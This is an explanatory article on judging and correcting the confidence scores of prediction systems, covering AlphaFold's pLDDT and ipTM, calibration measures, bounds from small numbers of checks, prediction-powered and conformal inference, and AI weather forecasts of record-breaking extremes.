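The percentages in the table come from a rather favourable sample, in which 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Only 2% of residues in the sample scored between 70 and 80, and another 2% scored below 70, so the figures for those two bands are less certain.

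### Why the errors cluster

Large errors tend to come in groups, often because a whole section of the protein has shifted or bent. This makes the biologist's estimate of 46 less firm than it would be if each residue's error were independent of the others. With independent errors, the true number would fall between about 34 and 58 for 95% of proteins like hers.

A model could predict each of two hinged domains perfectly but get the angle between them wrong by 10 degrees. If the predicted and experimental structures were aligned on the first domain, an atom in the second domain 30 ångströms from the hinge axis would be off by 5.2 ångströms, and every atom in that domain more than about 11.5 ångströms from the axis would be off by more than 2. Yet distances within the second domain would all be correct, so its residues, apart from those near the hinge, would have an lDDT close to 100, and a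 pLDDT of 95 for them would be accurate.

Terwilliger and colleagues found this pattern in their predictions. For atoms 4 to 8 ångströms apart, the predicted distance was typically off by 0.1 ångströms, which is also the typical difference between two crystals of the same protein. For atoms about 50 ångströms apart, it was typically off by 0.7 ångströms, compared with a difference of 0.4 between crystals. The team then bent each prediction smoothly towards the deposited structure, which removes gradual distortions and shifts of whole domains but not local mistakes. This reduced the median error over a whole chain from 1.0 to 0.4 ångströms. The same treatment reduced the difference between pairs of crystals from 0.6 to 0.4 ångströms.

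pLDDT estimates agreement over short distances, but the table lists position errors after an overlay of the whole chain. So the 10% of high-confidence residues that are off by more than 2 ångströms don't show that pLDDT is badly calibrated. Terwilliger and colleagues regard their results as consistent with DeepMind's finding that pLDDT is equally likely to be too high or too low.

Suppose the biologist's pocket consists of eight residues, all with a pLDDT above 90. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one residue is off by more than 2 ångströms would be 57%. If all eight were always displaced together, the chance would be 10%, and the pocket would probably keep its shape when displaced. The true figure is somewhere between the two. pLDDT is the relevant score for the pocket's backbone if the pocket is within one domain, but she needs the PAE if it lies between two domains.

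### Measuring calibration

To use a confidence score in a decision, one often wants a probability, such as the chance that a predicted complex is good enough to build on. Let p be the stated probability for a prediction, and let y be 1 if the prediction turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The system is calibrated if

P(y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that it gives out. Researchers commonly measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, often ten of equal width, and take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

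ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average p in bin b|

Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower values are better for both. The system from the first section shows how they differ. It gave 90% confidence to 100 predictions, of which 72 were right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 40 were right.

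| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as given | 0.19 | 0.257 |
| 56% for all 200 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 72% and 40%, corrected | 0 | 0.221 |

The useless constant in the middle row and the corrected scores in the last row have the same ECE. The corrected scores have a better Brier score, because it also measures discrimination. The original scores have a worse Brier score than the constant because their overconfidence outweighs the benefit of their ranking. The last row shows that relabelling the scores is enough to fix this.

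### Turning ipTM into a probability

Biologists often keep only the predicted complexes whose ipTM is above a chosen cutoff. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) examines how many of these complexes are right. It uses DockQ, a measure from 0 to 1 that compares the predicted and experimental contact surfaces. DockQ combines the share of real contacts that the prediction reproduces with two measures of how far the chains are out of place. By convention, acceptable quality starts at a DockQ of 0.23, medium at 0.49 and high at 0.80.

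ipTM, AlphaFold's confidence score for the interface between chains, ranked antibody complexes well but was a poor estimate of the probability that a model was correct. Across 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of 1,257 antibody complexes, an acceptable model had a higher ipTM than an unacceptable one 93% of the time. Read as a probability, ipTM had an expected calibration error of 0.15 for acceptable quality and 0.33 for high quality. Some of this error is unavoidable. Fewer of the models above a given ipTM meet a stricter standard, so a single score can't equal the separate probabilities of reaching acceptable, medium and high quality. The same problem affects pDockQ2, which was fitted to predict DockQ, a measure of how closely a modelled interface matches the experimental one.

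Sagadinov and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which needs only a set of predictions whose true quality is known. Among functions that never decrease as the score rises, it picks the one with the smallest total squared error against the outcomes. The table illustrates this with eight invented complexes, where 1 means that a complex meets the standard and 0 means that it does not.

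| ipTM | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| High quality? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

For acceptable quality, the method works up from the lowest score, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The complex at 0.45 passes and the one at 0.52 fails, so a non-decreasing function cannot match both. The method pools them and gives each the average, 0.5. The complex at 0.60 also fails. Its value of 0 is below 0.5, so it joins the pool and the average drops to a third. Higher up, the pass at 0.78 and the failure at 0.85 average 0.5. That is below the value of 1 at 0.71, so the method pools all three at two-thirds.

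A new complex with an ipTM of 0.80 would then have a 67% chance of being acceptable and a 50% chance of being of high quality. The method never reverses the order of the complexes, although some that had different scores now tie. The 0 and the 1 at the ends are too extreme because they are based on very few complexes, so the method needs more than eight complexes.

The correction worked well when there was enough data. The next table gives the results for the antibody complexes, 1,922 complexes of various kinds, and a separate collection of 304 from the AlphaFold database. The researchers fitted the correction on older antibody complexes and tested it on newer ones. For the varied complexes, they always tested it on complexes left out of the fit. For the 304, they reused the correction from the varied complexes unchanged.

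| Complexes | DockQ standard | ECE of raw ipTM | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Antibody | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Antibody | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Varied | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Varied | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Varied | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| AlphaFold database | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| AlphaFold database | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AlphaFold database | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

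On the last collection, the borrowed correction made the scores worse at two of the three standards. ipTM still ranked these complexes nearly as well as the others, so the change was in the success rate at a given score. Suppose, for example, that predictions with an ipTM of 0.7 are correct 90% of the time for bacterial complexes and 50% of the time for viral ones. A correction fitted to an even mixture would give 70%, which is wrong for both groups and would mislead a laboratory that works only on viruses.

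The remedy was to refit on a few complexes from the new collection. At the high-quality standard, even the smallest sets tested, starting from five complexes, clearly improved on the raw score. At the other two standards, where raw ipTM was already fairly well calibrated, lowering the ECE took about 30 complexes, and the Brier score improved more slowly. For antibodies, 50 models with known answers were enough to beat the raw score at every standard, with little further gain beyond 500 to 1,000. Models of the same complex tend to be right or wrong together, so a laboratory should count solved complexes rather than generated models.

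A corrected ipTM estimates whether the predicted fit is right, assuming that the proteins do bind. Experiments had shown that all 304 complexes exist, and the researchers left out the collection's 367 controls, such as pairs of proteins that don't bind, because those have no true interface to compare with. Someone screening thousands of pairs to find out which ones bind can't use the corrected score as it stands, because most of the pairs may not bind.

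Ranking one complex above another is also easier than choosing the best of many models of the same complex. At CASP16, entrants could pick five models for each target from a pool that usually held 8,040. Fadini and colleagues found that the most successful pick for each complex had an average true rank of 62nd in the pool, measured by DockQ. For complexes made of different proteins, AlphaFold's own ipTM and pTM scores did better than the methods entrants had designed for the purpose.

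### CASP's view of the builders' estimates

In its description of the 2026 round, CASP calls the accuracy estimates that model builders provide "consistently reliable". It no longer asks outside groups to estimate the accuracy of single-protein models, though it still asks them to do so for the interfaces of complexes.

That judgement is consistent with the errors that Terwilliger and colleagues found, because CASP grades the estimates on what they were designed to predict. In 2024, assessors compared pLDDT with the actual lDDT on 93 domains. They assessed each domain separately, so a wrong angle between two domains hardly affected the result. A system can do well on this test if it is right about local distances, even if the rest of the chain is wrong. Fadini and colleagues found that, at the interfaces of complexes, AlphaFold 3's pLDDT was still a good guide to local shape but was less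 accurate for measures of how the chains fit together. The problem with ipTM is different, because CASP has mostly used it to rank models, which it does well, whereas Sagadinov and colleagues tested it as a probability.

Crystallographers have practical evidence that pLDDT is informative. When they use a predicted structure to help interpret new experimental data, they can give less weight to the parts with low pLDDT. Fadini and colleagues calculated that this weighting raises the structure's expected agreement with the data by about 15% on average. For predictions from AlphaFold 3's public server, the gain was about 35%, partly because every atom has a separate score.

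The word "consistently" needs some caution, however, because Fadini and colleagues found little sign that entrants had changed the scores AlphaFold gave them, and all the best estimates came from groups that had used AlphaFold 3. The reliable estimates from dozens of groups are therefore more like repeated tests of one or two systems than dozens of independent successes. Systems other than AlphaFold may do less well. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* rated the estimates from ESMFold, which predicts structures with a protein language model, as slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 2's.

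For 2026, CASP added self-assessment for RNA and DNA structures and for proteins with small molecules attached. Predictions of these structures are wrong more often than predictions of proteins alone, so biologists who use them have more need of reliable confidence scores. But the scores have a much shorter record than pLDDT has for proteins, which gives biologists less reason to assume they are reliable.

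## How much can a few expensive checks establish?

A laboratory that uses one of these less tested scores can build its own record by testing some of the predictions. If each test takes months or costs thousands of dollars, the laboratory may get a few dozen results. Those results can reveal a poor system and correct an average taken over thousands of predictions, but they can't show that errors are very rare or that a particular untested prediction is right.

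### What a clean record shows

Suppose a laboratory picks 60 predictions at random, tests them and finds every one correct. If the system's true failure rate is p, each prediction passes with a probability of 1 − p, and all n pass with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

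For 60 checks the bound is 4.9%, so the laboratory can't rule out a system that gets nearly one prediction in 20 wrong. To bring the bound down to 1%, it needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 checks without a failure. A single failure along the way raises the number to 473. At RCSB PDB's estimate of $100,000 for a protein structure, 299 checks would cost about $30 million.

Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in short series of keyhole operations. The paper applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or their life to a major blood-vessel injury. It found that the true rate could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

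The actual failure rate may be far lower than this worst-case bound. But the bound can also be too low, because the formula treats the checks as independent. If the 60 predictions come from six protein families, and the system gets each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, the laboratory effectively has only six independent checks, and the bound rises to 39%.

### Rare hits among many candidates

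Even a 1% error rate can be too high when a system searches for something rare. Suppose it screens a million molecules, of which 1 in 1,000 has the desired property. It flags 95% of the good molecules (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99% of the others (its specificity). Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for the share of cases that a system flags, where prevalence is the share that are truly good:

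share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Here that is 0.00095 + 0.00999, or 10,940 molecules in the million. Only 950 of them are good, about 9%. The other 9,990 are false alarms from the huge pool of bad molecules. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | Flagged | Truly good | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
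| As described | 10,940 | 950 | 9% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 10,990 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1,949 | 950 | 49% |
| Half of all molecules good | 480,000 | 475,000 | 99% |

The last row shows how benchmarks with equal numbers of good and bad cases can mislead. A system could be correct on 99% of the molecules it flags in such a test but on only 9% of those it flags in a real search.

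A laboratory would also struggle to tell whether the first or third row applies to its system. If it runs the system on 299 molecules known to be bad and the system flags none of them, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, but nine-tenths of the molecules on the system's list could still be false alarms. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the laboratory would need to test 2,995 bad molecules without a false alarm.

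A list in which 9% of the molecules are good can still be very valuable. Finding one good molecule would take about 1,000 tests at random, but only about 12 from the list. Whether testing the list is worthwhile depends on the price of a test.

### Why top-ranked candidates disappoint

Few laboratories can test 10,940 molecules, so most start with the ones the system scores highest. Those scores will usually be too high, because molecules reach the top of a long list partly by being good and partly because the system's errors happened to favour them. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

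*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement for the best-scoring of K candidates. When the candidates have no error in common, it is

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K scores typically exceeds the average. For scores that follow a bell curve, κ is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

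Suppose the true values and the errors each have a spread of 1. The scores then have a spread of 1.41, and h² is 0.5. The best-scoring of 10 candidates is overrated by 1.1 on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by 2.3. The winner among 1,000 is still an excellent choice, because its true value is also 2.3 above the average, but that is only half as far above the average as its score. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, corrected the figures from their earlier simulations and confirmed that this overrating shrinks as the true values move further apart.

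A pass mark causes the same problem even when nothing is ranked. If a molecule's true value is one unit below the mark and the error has a spread of one unit, the molecule passes 16% of the time. When it does, its score is too high by 1.53 units on average.

One remedy is to pull every score towards the average, by half in the example above. If all the errors have the same spread, this makes the expectations realistic without changing the ranking. If some molecules have noisier scores than others, the correction pulls the noisier scores further, which can change which molecule comes first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on which of three aims a decision-maker has.

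A calibrated confidence score needs no further correction, which is one benefit of the isotonic recalibration that Sagadinov and colleagues used. But this holds for the highest-scoring candidates only if the score is calibrated at the very top of the scale, where few known answers are available to fit it.

The more direct remedy is to take a new measurement of the chosen candidate. Asking the same model to rate its own choice doesn't help, because the errors that made the candidate win also inflate the rating. Evaluating a choice with the model that made it is common in other fields. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 53 papers open to this problem.

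### Combining many predictions with a few measurements

Sometimes a scientist needs an accurate average rather than accurate individual predictions. For example, she may want the average stability of 10,000 proteins and have predictions for all of them but measurements for only 100. Averaging the predictions would carry over any systematic error, while averaging the 100 measurements would make no use of the predictions.

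Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their method averages the predictions, uses the measured cases to estimate how far the predictions are off on average, and subtracts that error:

estimate = (average of N predictions) − (average of prediction minus measurement in n checked cases)

Its variance is the sum of the uncertainties in the two averages:

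variance = σ²(prediction − measurement) / n + σ²(prediction) / N

Suppose the measurements have a spread of 10. An average of 100 of them has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1.0. If the differences between prediction and measurement have a spread of 3, and the 10,000 predictions have a spread of 9.5, the combined estimate has a standard error of

√(3²/100 + 9.5²/10,000) = √(0.0900 + 0.0090) ≈ 0.31

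Without the predictions, it would take a sample of about 1,000 measurements to do as well. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 checks, so adding another million predictions would hardly reduce it.

If the 10,000 predictions average 52.0, and those in the checked cases are too high by 1.5 on average, the corrected estimate is 50.5, with a 95% interval from 49.9 to 51.1. Treating the predictions as measurements would give an interval from 51.8 to 52.2, which is a third as wide but probably does not contain the true average.

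Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on AlphaFold predictions. Cells attach small chemical groups to proteins after making them, and biologists wanted to know whether these modifications are more common in regions with no fixed shape. An earlier study had used AlphaFold to predict which regions those are. The team took 10,803 residues from that study and, in each of 100 trials, treated a random subset as measured and hid the answers for the rest. They estimated the odds ratio, which is above 1 if modified residues are more likely than others to lie in regions with no fixed shape. They needed 316 measured residues to show that the ratio was above 1 when they also used the predictions, and 799 when they didn't. Treating the predictions as the truth gave a very narrow interval but substantially overestimated the ratio.

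That is a saving of 60%. In five other applications in the same paper, including studies of spiral galaxies and deforestation in the Amazon, the saving ranged from 15% to 58%. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb for planning such studies is that, when predictions are plentiful, the number of measurements needed falls by a fraction of about R². R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, so an R² of 0.5 roughly halves the number of measurements.

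Poor predictions can make matters worse. If the differences in the example had a spread of 15, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight λ to the predictions:

estimate = average measurement + λ × (average of N predictions − average prediction in the n checked cases)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The program chooses λ from the data, and the paper describes the result as "essentially never worse" than either. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for large samples but can fail for small ones, because the same few measurements are used both to choose λ and to make the estimate. For bell-shaped data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and measurements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which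 is 0.10 for n = 100 measurements and 0.24 for n = 20. A good narrow system should easily exceed both thresholds. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual way of computing the intervals tends to make them too narrow, and that using half the measurements to choose λ and the other half to make the estimate avoids this.

The method doesn't assume that the predictions are accurate, but it does assume that the measured cases are a random sample and that the system hasn't trained on them. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated both assumptions using data on 46,418 housing prices. When they trained a model on 2,000 cases and reused 1,000 of those as the measured sample, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time for most of the quantities they estimated. Because of this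 data leakage, the model made unusually small errors on the measured cases, so the correction was too small.

If no suitable system exists yet, a scientist can train one on part of the measured data and use it to predict the rest, then swap the parts. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) worked out how to do this without using a case's own measurement to predict that case.

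Non-random sampling was harder to correct for. When Song and colleagues made expensive houses more likely to enter the measured sample, every method they tried gave biased answers, including the one that used only measurements. The Protein Data Bank has a similar bias, towards rigid proteins.

### An error margin for a single prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades. The method requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

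Suppose a system predicts the temperature at which a protein falls apart, and a laboratory wants margins that contain the true value 90% of the time. In the simplest version, it proceeds as follows:

1. It measures 19 proteins that the system didn't train on.
2. It works out the size of the system's error on each one and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
3. It multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary, and gets 18.
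4. It takes the 18th smallest error, say 6 degrees, as the margin.

If the system predicts 62 degrees for a new protein, the laboratory reports 56 to 68. The new protein's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking if the protein is a random draw from the same pool as the other 19. The chance that its error falls in one of the lowest 18 places is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

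For yes-or-no questions and other categories, the method gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the general guarantee that the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate chosen in advance. A poor system still gets valid sets, but they are large. For a gene variant, the set may include both "harmful" and "harmless", so it is sure to contain the true answer but doesn't help a doctor.

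A laboratory needs at least 9 checks for a finite margin at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With fewer checks, the position calculated in step 3 is past the end of the list of errors.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This assumption fails if the new protein comes from a different population. It also fails if the laboratory picks the protein because its score was the highest of 1,000, since the margin came from ordinary proteins and the chosen protein's error is likely to be larger than theirs.

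Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all new cases. Suppose 90% of the proteins are soluble and the other 10% sit in membranes, and the margin covers 95% of the soluble proteins but only 45% of the membrane proteins. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but the margin would fail 55% of the time for a scientist who works on membrane proteins. She can fix this by computing a separate margin from membrane proteins alone, which requires at least nine checks on them.

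She cannot continue narrowing down to the individual protein. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, for arbitrary continuous data, no method can guarantee coverage for every particular input. Nobody has measured other cases exactly like the new one, so any claim about it depends on assuming that similar cases have similar errors. Averages over a narrow group have the same problem. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to questions about one kind of case and notes that few measurements are close enough to be informative, so the estimates are highly variable.

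### Choosing which cases to check

All these methods are simplest when the predictions to check are chosen at random, but laboratories rarely choose them that way. They may test doubtful predictions because those seem most likely to be wrong, or promising ones because those might lead to a drug.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 predictions and marks 9,000 as confident and 1,000 as doubtful. If 5% of the confident ones and 40% of the doubtful ones are wrong, the overall error rate is 8.5%. A laboratory that checks only doubtful predictions will estimate the rate at about 40%, and one that checks only confident predictions will estimate it at about 5%. Checking more predictions from the same group won't bring either estimate closer to 8.5%.

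Stratified sampling avoids the bias by checking some of each group at random and weighting the results by the size of the group. With 100 checks, the best division here is about 80 confident predictions and 20 doubtful ones. A typical result would be:

| Group | Predictions | Checked | Found wrong | Predictions each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 80 | 4 | 112.5 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 50 |

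The raw count is 12 errors in 100 checks, or 12%. Weighting each error by the number of cases its check represents gives 4 × 112.5 + 8 × 50 = 850 errors in 10,000 cases, so the correct estimate is 8.5%. Its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 100 purely random checks. The gain is useful but modest, since about 130 random checks would give the same precision.

Active testing takes this further by giving every prediction its own chance of being checked, which is higher where the system is more likely to be wrong. *Active Testing* (2021), which introduced the method, warns that picking the least certain cases without a correction will probably overestimate the error. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply the same idea to averages of any quantity. Their estimate is

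estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × cᵢ/πᵢ ]

In this formula, n is the number of all cases, fᵢ is the prediction for case i, yᵢ is its true value and πᵢ is its chance of being checked. The value cᵢ is 1 if the laboratory checks case i and 0 if it doesn't. A case with a one-in-ten chance of being checked counts ten times if it is checked, because it also stands in for nine similar cases that weren't. On average cᵢ/πᵢ equals 1, so the estimate is unbiased even if the system's confidence is misleading.

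But misleading confidence does make the estimate unstable. If the system is almost sure of a prediction and the laboratory gives it a one-in-1,000 chance of being checked, an error found by that check will count 1,000 times. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some purely random checks, so that no case has a very small chance. In a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, their method needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with random checks, so most of the reduction came from having predictions. In census data on age and income, choosing which cases to check mattered more, and the method needed over 60% fewer checks than when they were random.

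*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) refines the choice of which cases to check when estimating a system's error rate. It uses a second, easy-to-run predictor to guess the system's error on every case, and concentrates the checks where that guess is likely to be inaccurate. On tables of numbers and on images, this gave reliable intervals for the error rate from substantially fewer checks than earlier methods.

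The formulas for the intervals assume a large sample, so they become unreliable with very few checks. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) returned to the question of protein modifications and shapeless regions, using 9,802 residues. When only a small number of checks was allowed, the intervals from active sampling sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have. A laboratory that can afford only 30 checks may do better with a simple random sample, which gives wider intervals but is harder to get wrong.

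### When a check is worth its price

For a single prediction, the decision comes down to comparing two costs. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs $50,000 and a check costs $3,000. If the check always reveals an error in time to avoid the loss, it is worth buying when

(1 − probability of being right) × 50,000 > 3,000

Suppose an error would cost the laboratory $50,000 and a check that catches every error costs $3,000. If the laboratory is 90% confident in the system's answer, its expected loss from going ahead without a check is $5,000, so it should check. At 95% confidence the expected loss is $2,500, less than the price of the check. The laboratory should buy the check only when its confidence is below 94%. If the check catches only 80% of errors, that threshold falls to 92.5%.

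Miscalibration can reverse the advice here too. If a system's stated confidence is 95% but it is right only 90% of the time, the laboratory will skip checks it should have bought and lose an extra $2,000 per prediction on average. An error in the score doesn't affect the decision if the stated and actual figures are on the same side of 94%. For example, the laboratory will still buy the check if the stated confidence is 90% and the system is right 72% of the time.

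The rule calls for the most reasonable estimate of the failure rate, whereas the upper bound from a clean record is a worst case. After 30 checks without a failure, the bound is 9.5%. That is above the 6% at which a check pays for itself, so the laboratory would go on checking every prediction if it used the bound in place of the system's own score. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the most reasonable estimate after those 30 checks is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The expected loss without a check is then about $1,560, roughly half the price of a check. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in this way, and recommends starting from whatever is already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds, such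 as those for successive steps of a project.

A laboratory that follows the rule strictly will never check predictions with a stated confidence above 94%, so it will never find out if they are less accurate than stated. It can guard against this by checking one in 20 of them at random. If the stated 95% is accurate, each check costs $3,000 and saves an average of $2,500, so the net cost averaged over all these predictions is $25 each. If the true figure is 90%, the laboratory will need many checks to find out. Fifty checks would turn up about five errors instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. Two hundred would turn up about 20 instead of 10, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

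## When does a good record stop applying?

Weather forecasters can check their predictions at no extra cost. Twice-daily temperature forecasts for the world's land outside Antarctica, on a standard grid of 244,450 cells, yield about 179 million comparisons a year, more than any protein laboratory will ever have. But even a record of this size is weak evidence of how well a system will forecast a heatwave hotter than any it contains. Similar doubts arise about predictions for a drug molecule in an unfamiliar protein pocket, or for a patient in a hospital whose data the developers never used.

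### AI weather forecasts from day to day

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move among them. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by fitting a physics-based model to old observations.

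ECMWF now runs both an AI system, AIFS, and a physics-based system, the IFS, every day. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS beats the IFS on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. ECMWF's newsletter says AIFS began issuing single forecasts in February 2025 and ensembles that July. An ensemble is a set of forecasts with small variations, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. ECMWF's evaluators also check AIFS for strange behaviour, and the centre's slides mention snowfall that shouldn't be there and some types of extreme weather that are too weak in the forecasts.

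For hurricanes, the strongest AI forecasts come from Google DeepMind. The National Hurricane Center (2026), which issues the official US forecasts, reports that its forecasts in 2025 beat most models, but that DeepMind's ensemble was slightly better at short range. A year later the lead had grown. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) put DeepMind ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific by early September. The centre's forecasters now consult DeepMind's output, so the comparison is no longer strictly between people and a machine.

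A hurricane's intensity has been harder to forecast than its position. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model was excellent on hurricane tracks but had no skill on intensity, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). One reason is that global weather data on a grid of about 28 kilometres blur a storm's peak winds, so a model trained on them learns winds that are too weak. To address this, DeepMind trained a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. Alet, Andersson and colleagues report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) that they settled the model's design before testing it on storms from 2023 to 2025, and for each test year trained it only on data from earlier years. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 230 kilometres on average,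 compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were also about 7 kilometres an hour more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

### Weather outside the record

In the FourCastNet experiment, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data. A control version that lost a random quarter of its training data but kept the strong cyclones still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so having less data overall does not explain why the version without strong cyclones failed. When that version started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone it had trained on, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it forecast the tracks about as well as the version trained on all the data, probably because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare.

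The researchers also tried removing only one ocean's strong cyclones from the training data. The model then forecast that ocean's Category 5 storms much better than when it was trained without strong cyclones from any ocean, apparently because it had learned from those in other oceans. Mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure were in the training data throughout but did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the different physics that drives them.

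Removing storms from a training set is artificial, so the next step was to look at records that were actually broken. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month, then identified every value in 2020 outside that range. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up about one in 1,100 of the year's comparisons. If a model's typical error were three times as large on those cases as on the rest, its overall error would rise by less than half a percent, too little for anyone to notice from the average.

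Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast with three leading AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and with operational versions of two of them. The AI models were mostly better on ordinary weather. On record-breaking weather, the physics-based forecast was more accurate at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old extreme. The results for 2018 were similar.

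A model that forecasts records too often can score well if it is tested only on days when a record was broken. The team therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecasts predicted a record, and the physics-based model still performed better.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied to that study in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, objecting that its AI models issue one forecast each and are trained to minimise squared error. This pushes a model towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 34 degrees and a 20% chance of 41, and the old record is 38. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35.4 degrees, which is below the record despite the 20% chance of breaking it.

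That explains why such models forecast too few records. I doesn't fully explain their larger errors on the records that did fall.

In the example, the average misses a 41-degree day by 5.6 degrees. A single run that picked one of the two outcomes at random would be right on one such day in five and off by 7 degrees on the other four, for a typical (root-mean-square) error of 6.3 degrees. That error is larger than the average's, so the physics-based forecast must have had some further advantage, perhaps its finer grid.

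Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles with other ensembles. They tested two DeepMind ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. The table includes a version of ECMWF's ensemble that is statistically corrected for its past errors, which is closer to what weather services publish. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records that fell for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score |
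|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

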